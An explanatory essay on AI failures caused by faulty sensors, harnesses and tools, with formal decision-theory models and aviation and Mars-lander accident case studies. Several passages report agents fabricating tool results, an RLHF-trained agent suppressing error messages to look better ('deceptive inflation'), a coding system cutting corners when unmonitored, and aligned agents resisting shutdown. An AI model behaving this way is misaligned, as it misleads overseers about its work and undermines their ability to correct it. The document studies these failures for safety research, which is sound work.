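# When AI systems misbehave because of their sensors, interfaces and tools

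## How a sound objective can produce bad behaviour

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm even if its objective is sound. The objective is whatever the system is trying to achieve, whether its designers wrote it down or the system learned it in training. A sensor may fail, a program may garble the input, or a tool may return false information, so that the system responds sensibly to a situation that isn't real. In other cases, the system chooses a good action but a later component changes it. AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend, has concentrated on how to specify objectives and how to find out which ones a system has learned. Failures of sensors, interfaces and tools can produce behaviour that looks just as bad from outside, but they often need a different repair. For example, retraining a robot may not fix a problem caused by its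 camera.

### The loop and the interface layer

Any system that acts runs in a loop. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action, after which the environment produces a new observation. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* places the same loop at the core of agents that run on large language models. A sensor takes a reading of the world, software crops, filters or summarises it, and the model uses the result to choose an action. A motor or a software tool carries out the action, and the sensor then takes a reading of the changed world.

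Safety engineers draw the loop in much the same way. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of slides on a hazard analysis method, splits the controller into a "process model", which holds the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which picks actions based on those beliefs. Thomas gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the computer registered that the craft was on the ground and disabled the thrusters, which would have been the right command if the craft had landed.

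The interface layer is everything in the loop between the model and the world, including the description of its surroundings that the model receives. Its observation channel brings facts to the model, and its action channel turns the model's outputs into effects. In a language-model agent, most of this layer is the harness, the software around the model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a context containing the task and earlier responses, and the model returns either a final answer or an action such as a tool call. The harness then parses that output, performs any action, appends the result to the context and repeats the cycle. The model therefore never handles a file directly and only receives text about it.

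That text can be false even when no sensor is broken. In one bug report that Chen and colleagues examined, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex compressed a long working session into a short note that omitted edits the agent had already made, so the agent made a new plan as though it had just started. According to *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), agents often fail because of how the harness exposes information and enables actions, not only because of the model's reasoning.

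A robot's camera can freeze and keep sending an old frame. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. When the camera on the robot's wrist freezes, little looks wrong at first, because the old picture still roughly matches the scene. During the first 20 steps, the robot's movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as they did with a working camera, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By steps 50 to 79, the median had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, and the robot was acting on a picture that no longer matched the scene.

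Suppose a company asks an agent to copy a folder of invoices to an archive and then delete the originals. The agent calls a tool that writes files, and the tool returns "success" without writing anything. The agent then deletes the originals and reports that the job is done. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes between an agent's report and the outcome in its engineering guidance. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

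The frozen frame and the false "success" are both silent faults, in which a channel delivers a well-formed value that is false or out of date. A loud fault comes with a sign that something is wrong, such as an error message.

### Four sources of bad behaviour

Harm in such a loop can start with a wrong objective, a wrong belief caused by false input, poor reasoning about true input, or a change to the action after the model chose it.

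| Source | Robot | Software agent | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Clears the table fast, whatever it breaks | Aims at a "done" message, with or without an archive | Training or instructions |
| False belief from false input | Reaches for the place where the bowl stood in an old frame | Deletes the originals after a false "success" | Observation channel |
| Poor reasoning about true input | Receives a clear image and misjudges the distance | Receives "write failed" and deletes anyway | The model's competence |
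| Action altered after the choice | Commands a light grip, but a miscalibrated motor crushes the cup | Names the right folder, but the harness cuts the path short and deletes the parent folder | Action channel |

Hazard analysis has long used a similar list. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) says an unsafe command could result from a controller's incorrect belief, a control algorithm that fails to enforce a constraint, incorrect feedback or sensor failure. Benchmarks for language-model agents tend to look for causes inside the agent. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failures into poor use of tools, pursuit of the wrong objective or fabrication, and incorrect reasoning from correct premises. These categories don't obviously cover a failure in which an agent uses the right tool correctly but gets false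 information back.

Agents often reason poorly about accurate input, and interfaces are not to blame for that. In an audit of 100 failed episodes across twelve models, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found that in 72 the agent mishandled evidence about what the task really required. A better sensor would not have helped in 21 of the 100, where the agent's own check printed the violation and the agent never made an edit to fix it.

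An action altered after the model chose it is hard to distinguish from a bad choice by the model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "tool misuse" to cover cases in which a benign goal results in a faulty tool call, such as an email to the wrong recipient. The error lies in the model's reasoning if the model wrote the wrong address, but in the action channel if the model wrote the right address and the harness replaced it. The email is the same either way, so only a record of the model's output can separate the two cases.

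The archive example combines two faults. The write never happened, which is a failure of the action channel, and the tool then returned a false report, which is a failure of the observation channel. If the tool had returned an accurate error message, the agent could have tried again or at least kept the originals.

### Restoring the inputs

To tell whether bad behaviour comes from the interface or the model, a tester can keep the model fixed, give it true inputs and working tools, and see whether its behaviour becomes acceptable. Suh and colleagues in effect made this comparison with a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The model succeeded in all ten trials with clean camera images, but in none when the wrist camera was frozen or blacked out.

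Few cases will be this clear. Language models can respond differently to an identical prompt, so a single replay proves little. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which deliberately broke tools in 1,920 trials with six models, found that even two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. The comparison therefore needs many runs on each side, and a standard of acceptable behaviour beyond finishing the task. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the other camera, which views the whole scene, the real robot still succeeded in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something other than its target.

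Repairing a faulty input can make a system's behaviour acceptable even when its objective is bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical coding system that learns to take shortcuts when human evaluators are unlikely to notice. If such a system took a shortcut because it noticed that a monitoring tool had broken, repairing the tool would make its behaviour acceptable again, but its objective would have been bad all along. We therefore also need to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the inputs had been true. Reaching for the bowl where the picture shows it would be acceptable if the picture were accurate, and so would deleting invoices if the backup had succeeded. Cutting corners because nobody is watching would be unacceptable even if nobody were watching. Decision-theoretic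 models make this question precise by separating what an agent values from the probabilities it assigns to states of the world.

A case that passes on both counts shows only that the objective was not at fault in that incident. The failure may still have more than one cause. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found across six benchmarks that the best harness depended on the model and the task, so anyone interpreting a failure has to look at the model, the harness and how they interact.

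### Where the line blurs

Learned perception can be treated as a sensor or as part of the model, so an investigator has to say which components a test holds fixed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street after its perception software misclassified the situation and its planner pulled the car over when it should have stayed put. The planner received false input, but the cameras may have supplied good images that a learned part of the car misread. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that older robots kept perception, decision and control in separate modules, while many newer ones learn a policy that maps sensor readings straight to actions. In a car with separate modules, an investigator can give the planner a correct classification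 and watch what it does. With a single network that runs from pixels to motor commands, the investigator can correct only the images, so any misreading of them counts as the model's error.

A model may also have had enough evidence to doubt its inputs. The robot with the frozen wrist camera still has a view of the scene, and it may have readings of its own joint positions (proprioception). If the arm moves while the wrist camera's picture stays the same, something is probably wrong. The policies that Suh and colleagues tested in simulation made little use of this evidence. When the wrist camera froze at the start of a task, success stayed near zero with or without joint readings. Language-model agents do somewhat better, but still not well. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials in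 which the tool returned a well-formed but false value. They also reported nonexistent problems at a rate of 26.8%, so part of the 58.8% may be guesswork. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents adopted corrupted tool returns even while questioning them.

Shah and colleagues offer a criterion for judging an agent that had grounds for doubt and went ahead. They count harm as misalignment when it has an "intrinsic" reason, meaning a factor the system could in principle predict, even if that factor shows up only in the network's internal activity and never in its words. Harm with an "extrinsic" reason is a mistake, as when an assistant jokes about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral. A frozen frame that nothing contradicts is extrinsic, but one that clashes with the joint readings may not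 be, if the clash leaves a trace inside the network. Fabrication is also hard to classify. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently asserted a result it had never obtained. An agent that repeats a tool's false number is passing on the tool's error, but if it fills a visible gap with a number of its own, the model is responsible for the fabrication, even though a working tool would have prevented it.

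A faulty channel can also distort the objective itself if the fault occurs during training. If the frozen camera also supplies the images used to compute the robot's reward, and it tends to freeze on a picture of the block in the bowl, the robot collects reward for doing nothing. Similarly, if developers score the archiving agent on the word "success" and never check the disk, training would reinforce whatever produces the word. Giving the finished model true inputs would not undo what it had learned, so it would fail the restoration test, and rightly, because its objective would already be wrong. Shah and colleagues include incorrect inputs to the training process, including the training data and the reward function, among their intrinsic reasons. This classification is a matter of definition, supported mostly by scenarios, and does not establish how often a broken sensor or tool has actually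 distorted an objective.

Attackers can use the same channels through which accidental faults occur. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can intercept a robot's sensor stream or edit a caution sign out of its camera images. A replayed frame may look the same to the model as a frozen one. But attackers pick the worst moment and the most damaging value, so failure rates under accidental faults are a poor guide to security. The focus here is mainly on accidental faults.

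### Whether these are alignment failures

Researchers disagree about whether the word "alignment" should cover such cases. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that does not know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. By this definition, the frozen camera and the false "success" are also mistakes, at least in their simplest forms. Shah and colleagues argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, the methods that contain human error should contain this kind of AI error about as well. These methods are testing, staged deployment, and "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect. They also treat misalignment as a property of the system itself, which can be assessed by examining the model, whereas assessing mistakes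 requires examining the whole deployment. They therefore leave mistakes to standard safety engineering. However, their paper concerns only harm severe enough to "significantly harm humanity", so we can infer little from its low ranking of mistakes about harms such as deleted invoices or injured pedestrians.

Others define alignment by what a system does. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. This requires "intent alignment", roughly a sound objective, and "capability robustness", the ability to perform well on that objective in unfamiliar conditions. The robot with the frozen camera has a sound objective but is not impact aligned. A review that accompanies the post objects that it leaves unclear what counts as performing "well", since no agent can do so under all conditions.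 The objection is relevant here because no controller can reliably find a bowl when every source of information about it has failed. Sinha and colleagues also define misalignment by behaviour, using "action misalignment" for a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes it. A miscalibrated gripper could cause this without any bad objective in the system.

This is partly a dispute over a label, but the practical question is whether ordinary safety engineering is enough. Ma and colleagues doubt that it is for robots, because small perception errors grow as they pass around the loop, components rarely report how uncertain their outputs are, and individually safe steps can combine into something unsafe. These are reasons to test whole systems, but hardly reasons to rename their failures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that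 most safety questions make no sense until we specify where and how people will use a model. They wrote chiefly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety work belongs in the model and some in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. For the frozen camera, engineers can do both by adding a timestamp check that rejects old frames and training the model to stop when its camera images don't match its joint readings.

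## What formal models predict when observations are false

Decision theory separates an agent's objective from its beliefs. It can therefore predict how a false observation changes the agent's behaviour while the objective stays fixed, and under what conditions a false observation also corrupts the objective.

### Belief and utility

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to bear on it in artificial intelligence. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, define it as a tuple (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, b₀). S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action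 a moves the world from state s to s′, and Z(o | a, s′) is the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and b₀ is the agent's initial belief, which assigns a probability to every state. The agent never sees the state itself. It sees o and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, and Z then weights each state by how well it explains the observation. For a single decision, the best action maximises Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), so it depends on belief as well as reward. (The belief b corresponds to the "process model" in Thomas's hazard-analysis slides.) The sensor enters the calculation only through Z, and the agent has to use its own estimate of Z. If that estimate is wrong, the belief will be wrong even if the agent makes no arithmetic errors.

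Suppose a vehicle approaches a stretch of road where an obstacle has a prior probability of 5%. Its sensor reports "clear". The vehicle's software assumes that the sensor misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty roads. Hitting an obstacle costs 1,000 and stopping costs 1. The probability of an obstacle, given the report, is

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%

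Driving on has an expected cost of about 0.53, which is less than 1, so the vehicle proceeds. But it is driving in fog, where the sensor misses 40% of obstacles. Changing the miss rate from 0.01 to 0.40 raises the probability of an obstacle to about 2.1% and the expected cost to about 21, so the vehicle should stop. This corrects the error without changing the costs assigned to each outcome.

This can happen even when the sensor detects most obstacles. The vehicle should stop whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.1%, which with these numbers occurs once the miss rate passes about 1.9%. Kraske and colleagues address the general problem of how far the true Z can drift from the assumed one before a fixed policy's expected reward falls below a set threshold. Allowing more drift never raises the worst-case reward, so a computer can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval.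 Their method handles models with tens of thousands of states.

The software could also treat fog as part of the unknown state. If it gave fog a probability of only 2.3%, the average miss rate would reach 1.9% and the vehicle would be at the point of stopping. The error in the example comes from leaving fog out altogether.

### Two sensors in one fog

An obvious remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose it also misses 40% of obstacles in fog, and it also reports "clear". If the two sensors err independently, the probability that both miss an obstacle is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If the fog makes both sensors miss the same obstacles, the second reading adds no information and the probability stays at 0.40.

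| Evidence | Probability of an obstacle | Expected cost of driving on | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "clear", assumed miss rate 1% | 0.05% | 0.53 | Proceed |
| One "clear", true miss rate 40% | 2.1% | 21 | Stop |
| Two "clear", independent errors at 40% | 0.85% | 8.5 | Stop |
| Two "clear", same fog blinds both | 2.1% | 21 | Stop |

This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent sensors or checks. If five foggy sensors all reported "clear" and their errors were independent, the probability would fall below 0.1%, but if the errors share a cause, no number of copies would bring it that low. Software that assumes independence and the 1% miss rate does much worse than it would with one sensor, because it calculates a probability of about 0.0005%, which is nearly 4,000 times too low.

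Sensor errors can share a cause even if they are independent in any given weather. Suppose the software is given that there is fog 20% of the time, but not whether there is fog now. Each sensor then misses 8.8% of obstacles on average. After one "clear", the probability of an obstacle is 0.47%, and the vehicle rightly stops. After two, software that squares 8.8% puts the probability at 0.04%, and the vehicle drives on. The correct chance that both sensors miss an obstacle is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.01², or about 3.2%. The probability of an obstacle is then 0.17%, and the vehicle should still stop. With this software, adding a second sensor that works as well as the first makes the vehicle less safe.

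### Worst-case errors

A POMDP fixes the error probabilities in advance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) instead analyzes the worst case, in which an adversary picks the errors. In its model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the world is in state s but the agent sees ν(s), which the adversary picks from a permitted set B(s). For a car that navigates by GPS, B(s) might contain every position within the receiver's margin of error. The agent acts on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true s. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and that its rule never changes.

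In an example with three states, the adversary shows state 1 as state 2, state 2 as state 1, and state 3 as state 1. A policy that is optimal with true observations earns no reward, while one that picks actions at random still earns some. Zhang and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind have no memoryless policy that is best in every state, so a designer has to trade safety in one situation against safety in another.

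They also show that the loss is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted error can cause, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|. This supports training a policy to act similarly on similar observations, which made agents considerably more robust in their experiments. But the bound is a weak guarantee. With a typical discount of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If the action probabilities shift by one percentage point, the bound allows a loss of 198 times the largest reward, which is close to the largest possible loss of 200 times.

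Memory helps because an agent can check a new observation against earlier ones. If state 3 always leads to state 1, and the adversary cannot disguise state 3, then an agent that remembers just having seen state 3 knows it is now in state 1, whatever the sensor shows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) found that policies with memory could be more robust in practice. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether memory also restores a policy that is best from every starting point. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does not always. A best policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, and the paper gives the first algorithm for approximating it.

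These results overstate the danger of accidental faults such as fog, which aren't timed to do the most harm. Planning for the worst case can also make a system too cautious. If an obstacle could look "clear" at any time, a vehicle that plans this way has to stop at every "clear" report, whatever the weather.

### Corrupted rewards

So far the agent has had the correct cost function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees the state correctly but may see the wrong reward. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), where C is a corruption function. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. The paper measures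 performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the true rewards.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r, and a different corruption function produces the same readings. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it acts the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half that of the worst policy. The robot's reading in the shower might be false, and so might its reading for baking cakes.

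Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can remain when only a few states can be corrupt, even if the world has no traps and plenty of reward. They construct cases in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the agent loses about 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. This holds even for an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats the readings purely as evidence, because it has no other evidence to check them against.

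An agent can also learn about a state's reward from a source outside that state. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most q states give corrupt reports, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, since most of the reports will then be true. If two states are corrupt, for example, five reports are enough. This method requires q to be a correct upper limit, and it would fail if a common cause corrupted three of the five reports.

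If no such reports are available, the agent can pick at random among states with high observed reward instead of always going to the highest. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this "quantilising" agent has an average regret of at most about 0.06. The simple version of this result assumes the agent can stay in any state, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true outside toy problems.

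### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two examples of a model's behaviour, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and training then maximises that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when people see only part of what the model did. It assumes that the evaluator sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected return under that belief. The training algorithm treats the evaluator as having seen everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks (G_obs) instead of the true return (G).

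In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 in total, and a successful CUDA installation is worth 11. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure, so it values the outcome at −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible error.

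| Policy | True average return | Return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the second policy unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure. In the paper's experiments, the switch happened at exactly the point the theory predicted.

A policy shows what Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation" when it looks better to evaluators than the truly optimal policy does and they overestimate it more. The opposite problem is "overjustification", in which an agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF picks a policy that is not truly optimal while rejecting one that is, the chosen policy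 must show at least one of these problems. Deceptive inflation does not require intent by definition, so a system could show it without representing the evaluator's beliefs.

Modelling what evaluators can see would sometimes help. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it three times. It failed in the example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the evaluator values the two cases separately. Real evaluators also don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models their beliefs about a smaller set of features. The learned reward function may also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability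 with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a function based only on the current observation can't distinguish situations that differ only in their history.

### Assistants that hide information for good reasons

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a log with missing lines isn't reliable evidence that an agent has learned a bad objective. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. In the version Emmons and colleagues study, each sees only part of the world. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person strictly more information.

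Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the machine's other software, and it cannot tell the person. Its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. In this game, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere with what the person sees, even though its objective is perfect.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers, by showing a false choice and watching the response. It may also interfere to make a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes. In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. A full manual gives the exact difference in value between the settings, while a summary only identifies the better one. For a person who errs more often when the options look close, the average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with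 the manual.

These results have limits. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information and the person plays optimally. In the CUDA case, it also doesn't need to interfere if there is a free and reliable way to send messages. A person who knows that the assistant always filters out incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. This kind of interference therefore leaves the person's beliefs accurate only if the person knows the assistant's policy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a related finding by Garber and colleagues, in which private information leads even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

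The RLHF-trained agent that suppresses errors and the assistant that shortens the list both withhold information. The assistant could do equally well without hiding anything if it had a way to send messages. But the agent would still suppress errors where it can, even if its users had a complete log, because its training has already rewarded it for doing so.

### When a false channel changes the objective

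A fault that occurs only after a system has finished training can't change what the system is trying to achieve. If the fog clears or someone corrects the miss rate, the vehicle acts well at once. A broken reward sensor can't change the goal either once the system has stopped learning, because nothing uses the sensor's readings.

The effect of a fault during training depends on which channel is faulty. Suppose a vehicle learns in constant fog, but its training program counts every collision correctly. It will learn to stop even when the sensor reports "clear". After someone fixes the sensor, the vehicle will still make unnecessary stops, each at a cost of 1. These stops would be a habit left over from training and wouldn't show that the vehicle had learned the wrong costs.

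Now suppose that the training program fails to record most collisions. If fewer than about 4.8% of collisions reach the reward signal, the average recorded penalty per collision falls below 48. This time the fault distorts the objective, so a vehicle trained on that signal would drive on in fog even if it correctly estimated the probability of an obstacle at 2.1%.

These two kinds of error can produce the same behavior. The vehicle drives on whenever the probability of an obstacle times the cost of a collision is less than 1. A vehicle that believes the probability is 0.05% and has the correct cost of 1,000 makes the same choice as one that believes 2.1% and has learned a cost of 25. An observer who watches either one drive into the fog can't tell which error it has made, but could find out by giving both the correct probability, because only the first would then stop. Lang and colleagues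 mention a similar obstacle in reward learning, where, without further assumptions, a learner cannot work out both what people value and how they turn their values into choices.

### From the models to real systems

Most of the theorems show that a failure is possible, but none shows how common it is. Zhang et al. and Emmons et al. each prove that at least one problem with a certain property exists. The worst cases in Everitt et al. depend on corruption occurring in the states where it does the most harm. The 40% miss rate in the fog example is an assumption, and somebody would have to measure the rate for a real car.

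A model also contains only the faults its designer thought to include. A POMDP with a state for fog can represent doubt about the sensor in fog, but it won't predict a software update that swaps two cameras. For the same reason, a calculated probability of 0.0005% may depend more on which faults the designer left out than on actual road conditions.

Real systems don't solve these models exactly. Kraske and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a POMDP is computationally hard over a limited number of steps and can be impossible in general. Kaplowitz and colleagues tested their algorithm on small games and on an Atari game with a horizon of 12 steps. Lang and colleagues used simulated evaluators, and Emmons and colleagues call for tests with human subjects. A trained neural network may not have separate parts that correspond to b and R, in which case an investigator would have to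 infer its belief and objective from its behaviour under different inputs. Control software with written rules is easier to compare with the theory, because investigators can read both the rule and the value the sensor supplied.

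## Investigations of aircraft and spacecraft with written control rules

Aircraft and spacecraft accidents are the clearest evidence that false information can make a system with a sound objective cause harm. Engineers had written down the control rules, so investigators could check directly whether those rules turned a false value into the harmful command. The systems described here were conventional automation without machine learning, so their failures don't show how a learned model would respond to false input.

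### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift. According to the pilot Albright (2019), the larger engines of the 737 MAX would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, so Boeing added a system called MCAS. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail.

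On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The sensor's reading was too high, and MCAS, which used only that sensor, pushed the nose down. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's later review of the design (FAA, 2020), MCAS reset whenever the pilots used an electric switch to bring the nose back up and then released it, and it issued another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the smaller tail surface that they control directly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

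Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. A single false angle-of-attack reading again activated MCAS. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down movements that the crew did not initiate and an impact six minutes after takeoff.

One nose-down command would have been a reasonable response if the angle really had been high. The repetition and the fixed steps were faults in the rule itself, and the FAA lists them separately from the reliance on one sensor. Correct sensor readings would have prevented both crashes, but the rule would still have been dangerous the next time a sensor failed.

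Boeing also relied on pilots to catch errors. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the company followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and a cockpit message was supposed to appear if the two sensors disagreed. The FAA found that the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

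### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three units that each reported the angle of attack. The true angle was about 2.3°, but unit 1 began to send occasional false values, or spikes, marked as valid, including one of 50.6°. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), concludes that the unit was probably attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another.

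The flight computers had a filter for such errors. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three units 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the error lasted more than one second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3. A short spike could therefore start the 1.2-second period, and a second spike could get through if it was present when the period ended.

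This happened on Flight 72, where 50.6° and 2.3° averaged to about 26°, high enough to trigger two protections against stalling. One moved the elevator by 4° and the other by 6°, and the nose dropped to 8.4° below level. The captain pulled back at once, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

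Airbus then replayed the event in a simulation. The pilots' recorded control movements could not explain the dive. When engineers added two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, the simulation reproduced the recorded elevator movement, provided the false 26° value lasted about 0.4 seconds. This is close to an ideal restoration test, because the rule stayed the same and only its input changed. Such software responds essentially the same way each time, so testers do not need the many repetitions that a language model requires.

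The filter's weakness came from an attempt to fix a different sensor problem. During a test flight in December 1991, a common-cause failure made the two sensors on the right side of an A340 temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus's safety assessment included the possibility that a falsely high angle would force the nose down. But the only cause listed was a simultaneous failure of two units, and the calculated probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour did not include the fault that later occurred.

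### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016, its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft began to swing, briefly rotating faster than its motion sensor could measure. The inquiry report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), found no fault in the sensor's measurements, and the sensor correctly flagged that it had reached its limit.

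While the flag was set, the software calculated Schiaparelli's orientation as if the craft were rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The flag lasted longer than the 15 milliseconds engineers had expected, and the error in the estimated orientation grew to about 165°. Schiaparelli was soon hanging almost upright under its parachute, but the software estimated that it was nearly upside down.

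The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this slanted distance into a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the craft's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of about −3.9 km. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters. It was supposed to turn them off once the craft's combined energy from height and speed was low enough, and the negative height met that condition immediately. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* notes that the thrusters shut down after 3 seconds instead of 30. Schiaparelli then fell 3.7 km in about 34 seconds and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

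The software had compared the radar with the estimate from the motion sensor, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from an error in the radar. They had also programmed the software to use the radar anyway after a time limit, because landing without it was impossible. The software therefore combined a correct distance with a false orientation and calculated a negative altitude, which no rule rejected. The radar echoes were further evidence that the estimate was wrong, since a radar pointing at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground.

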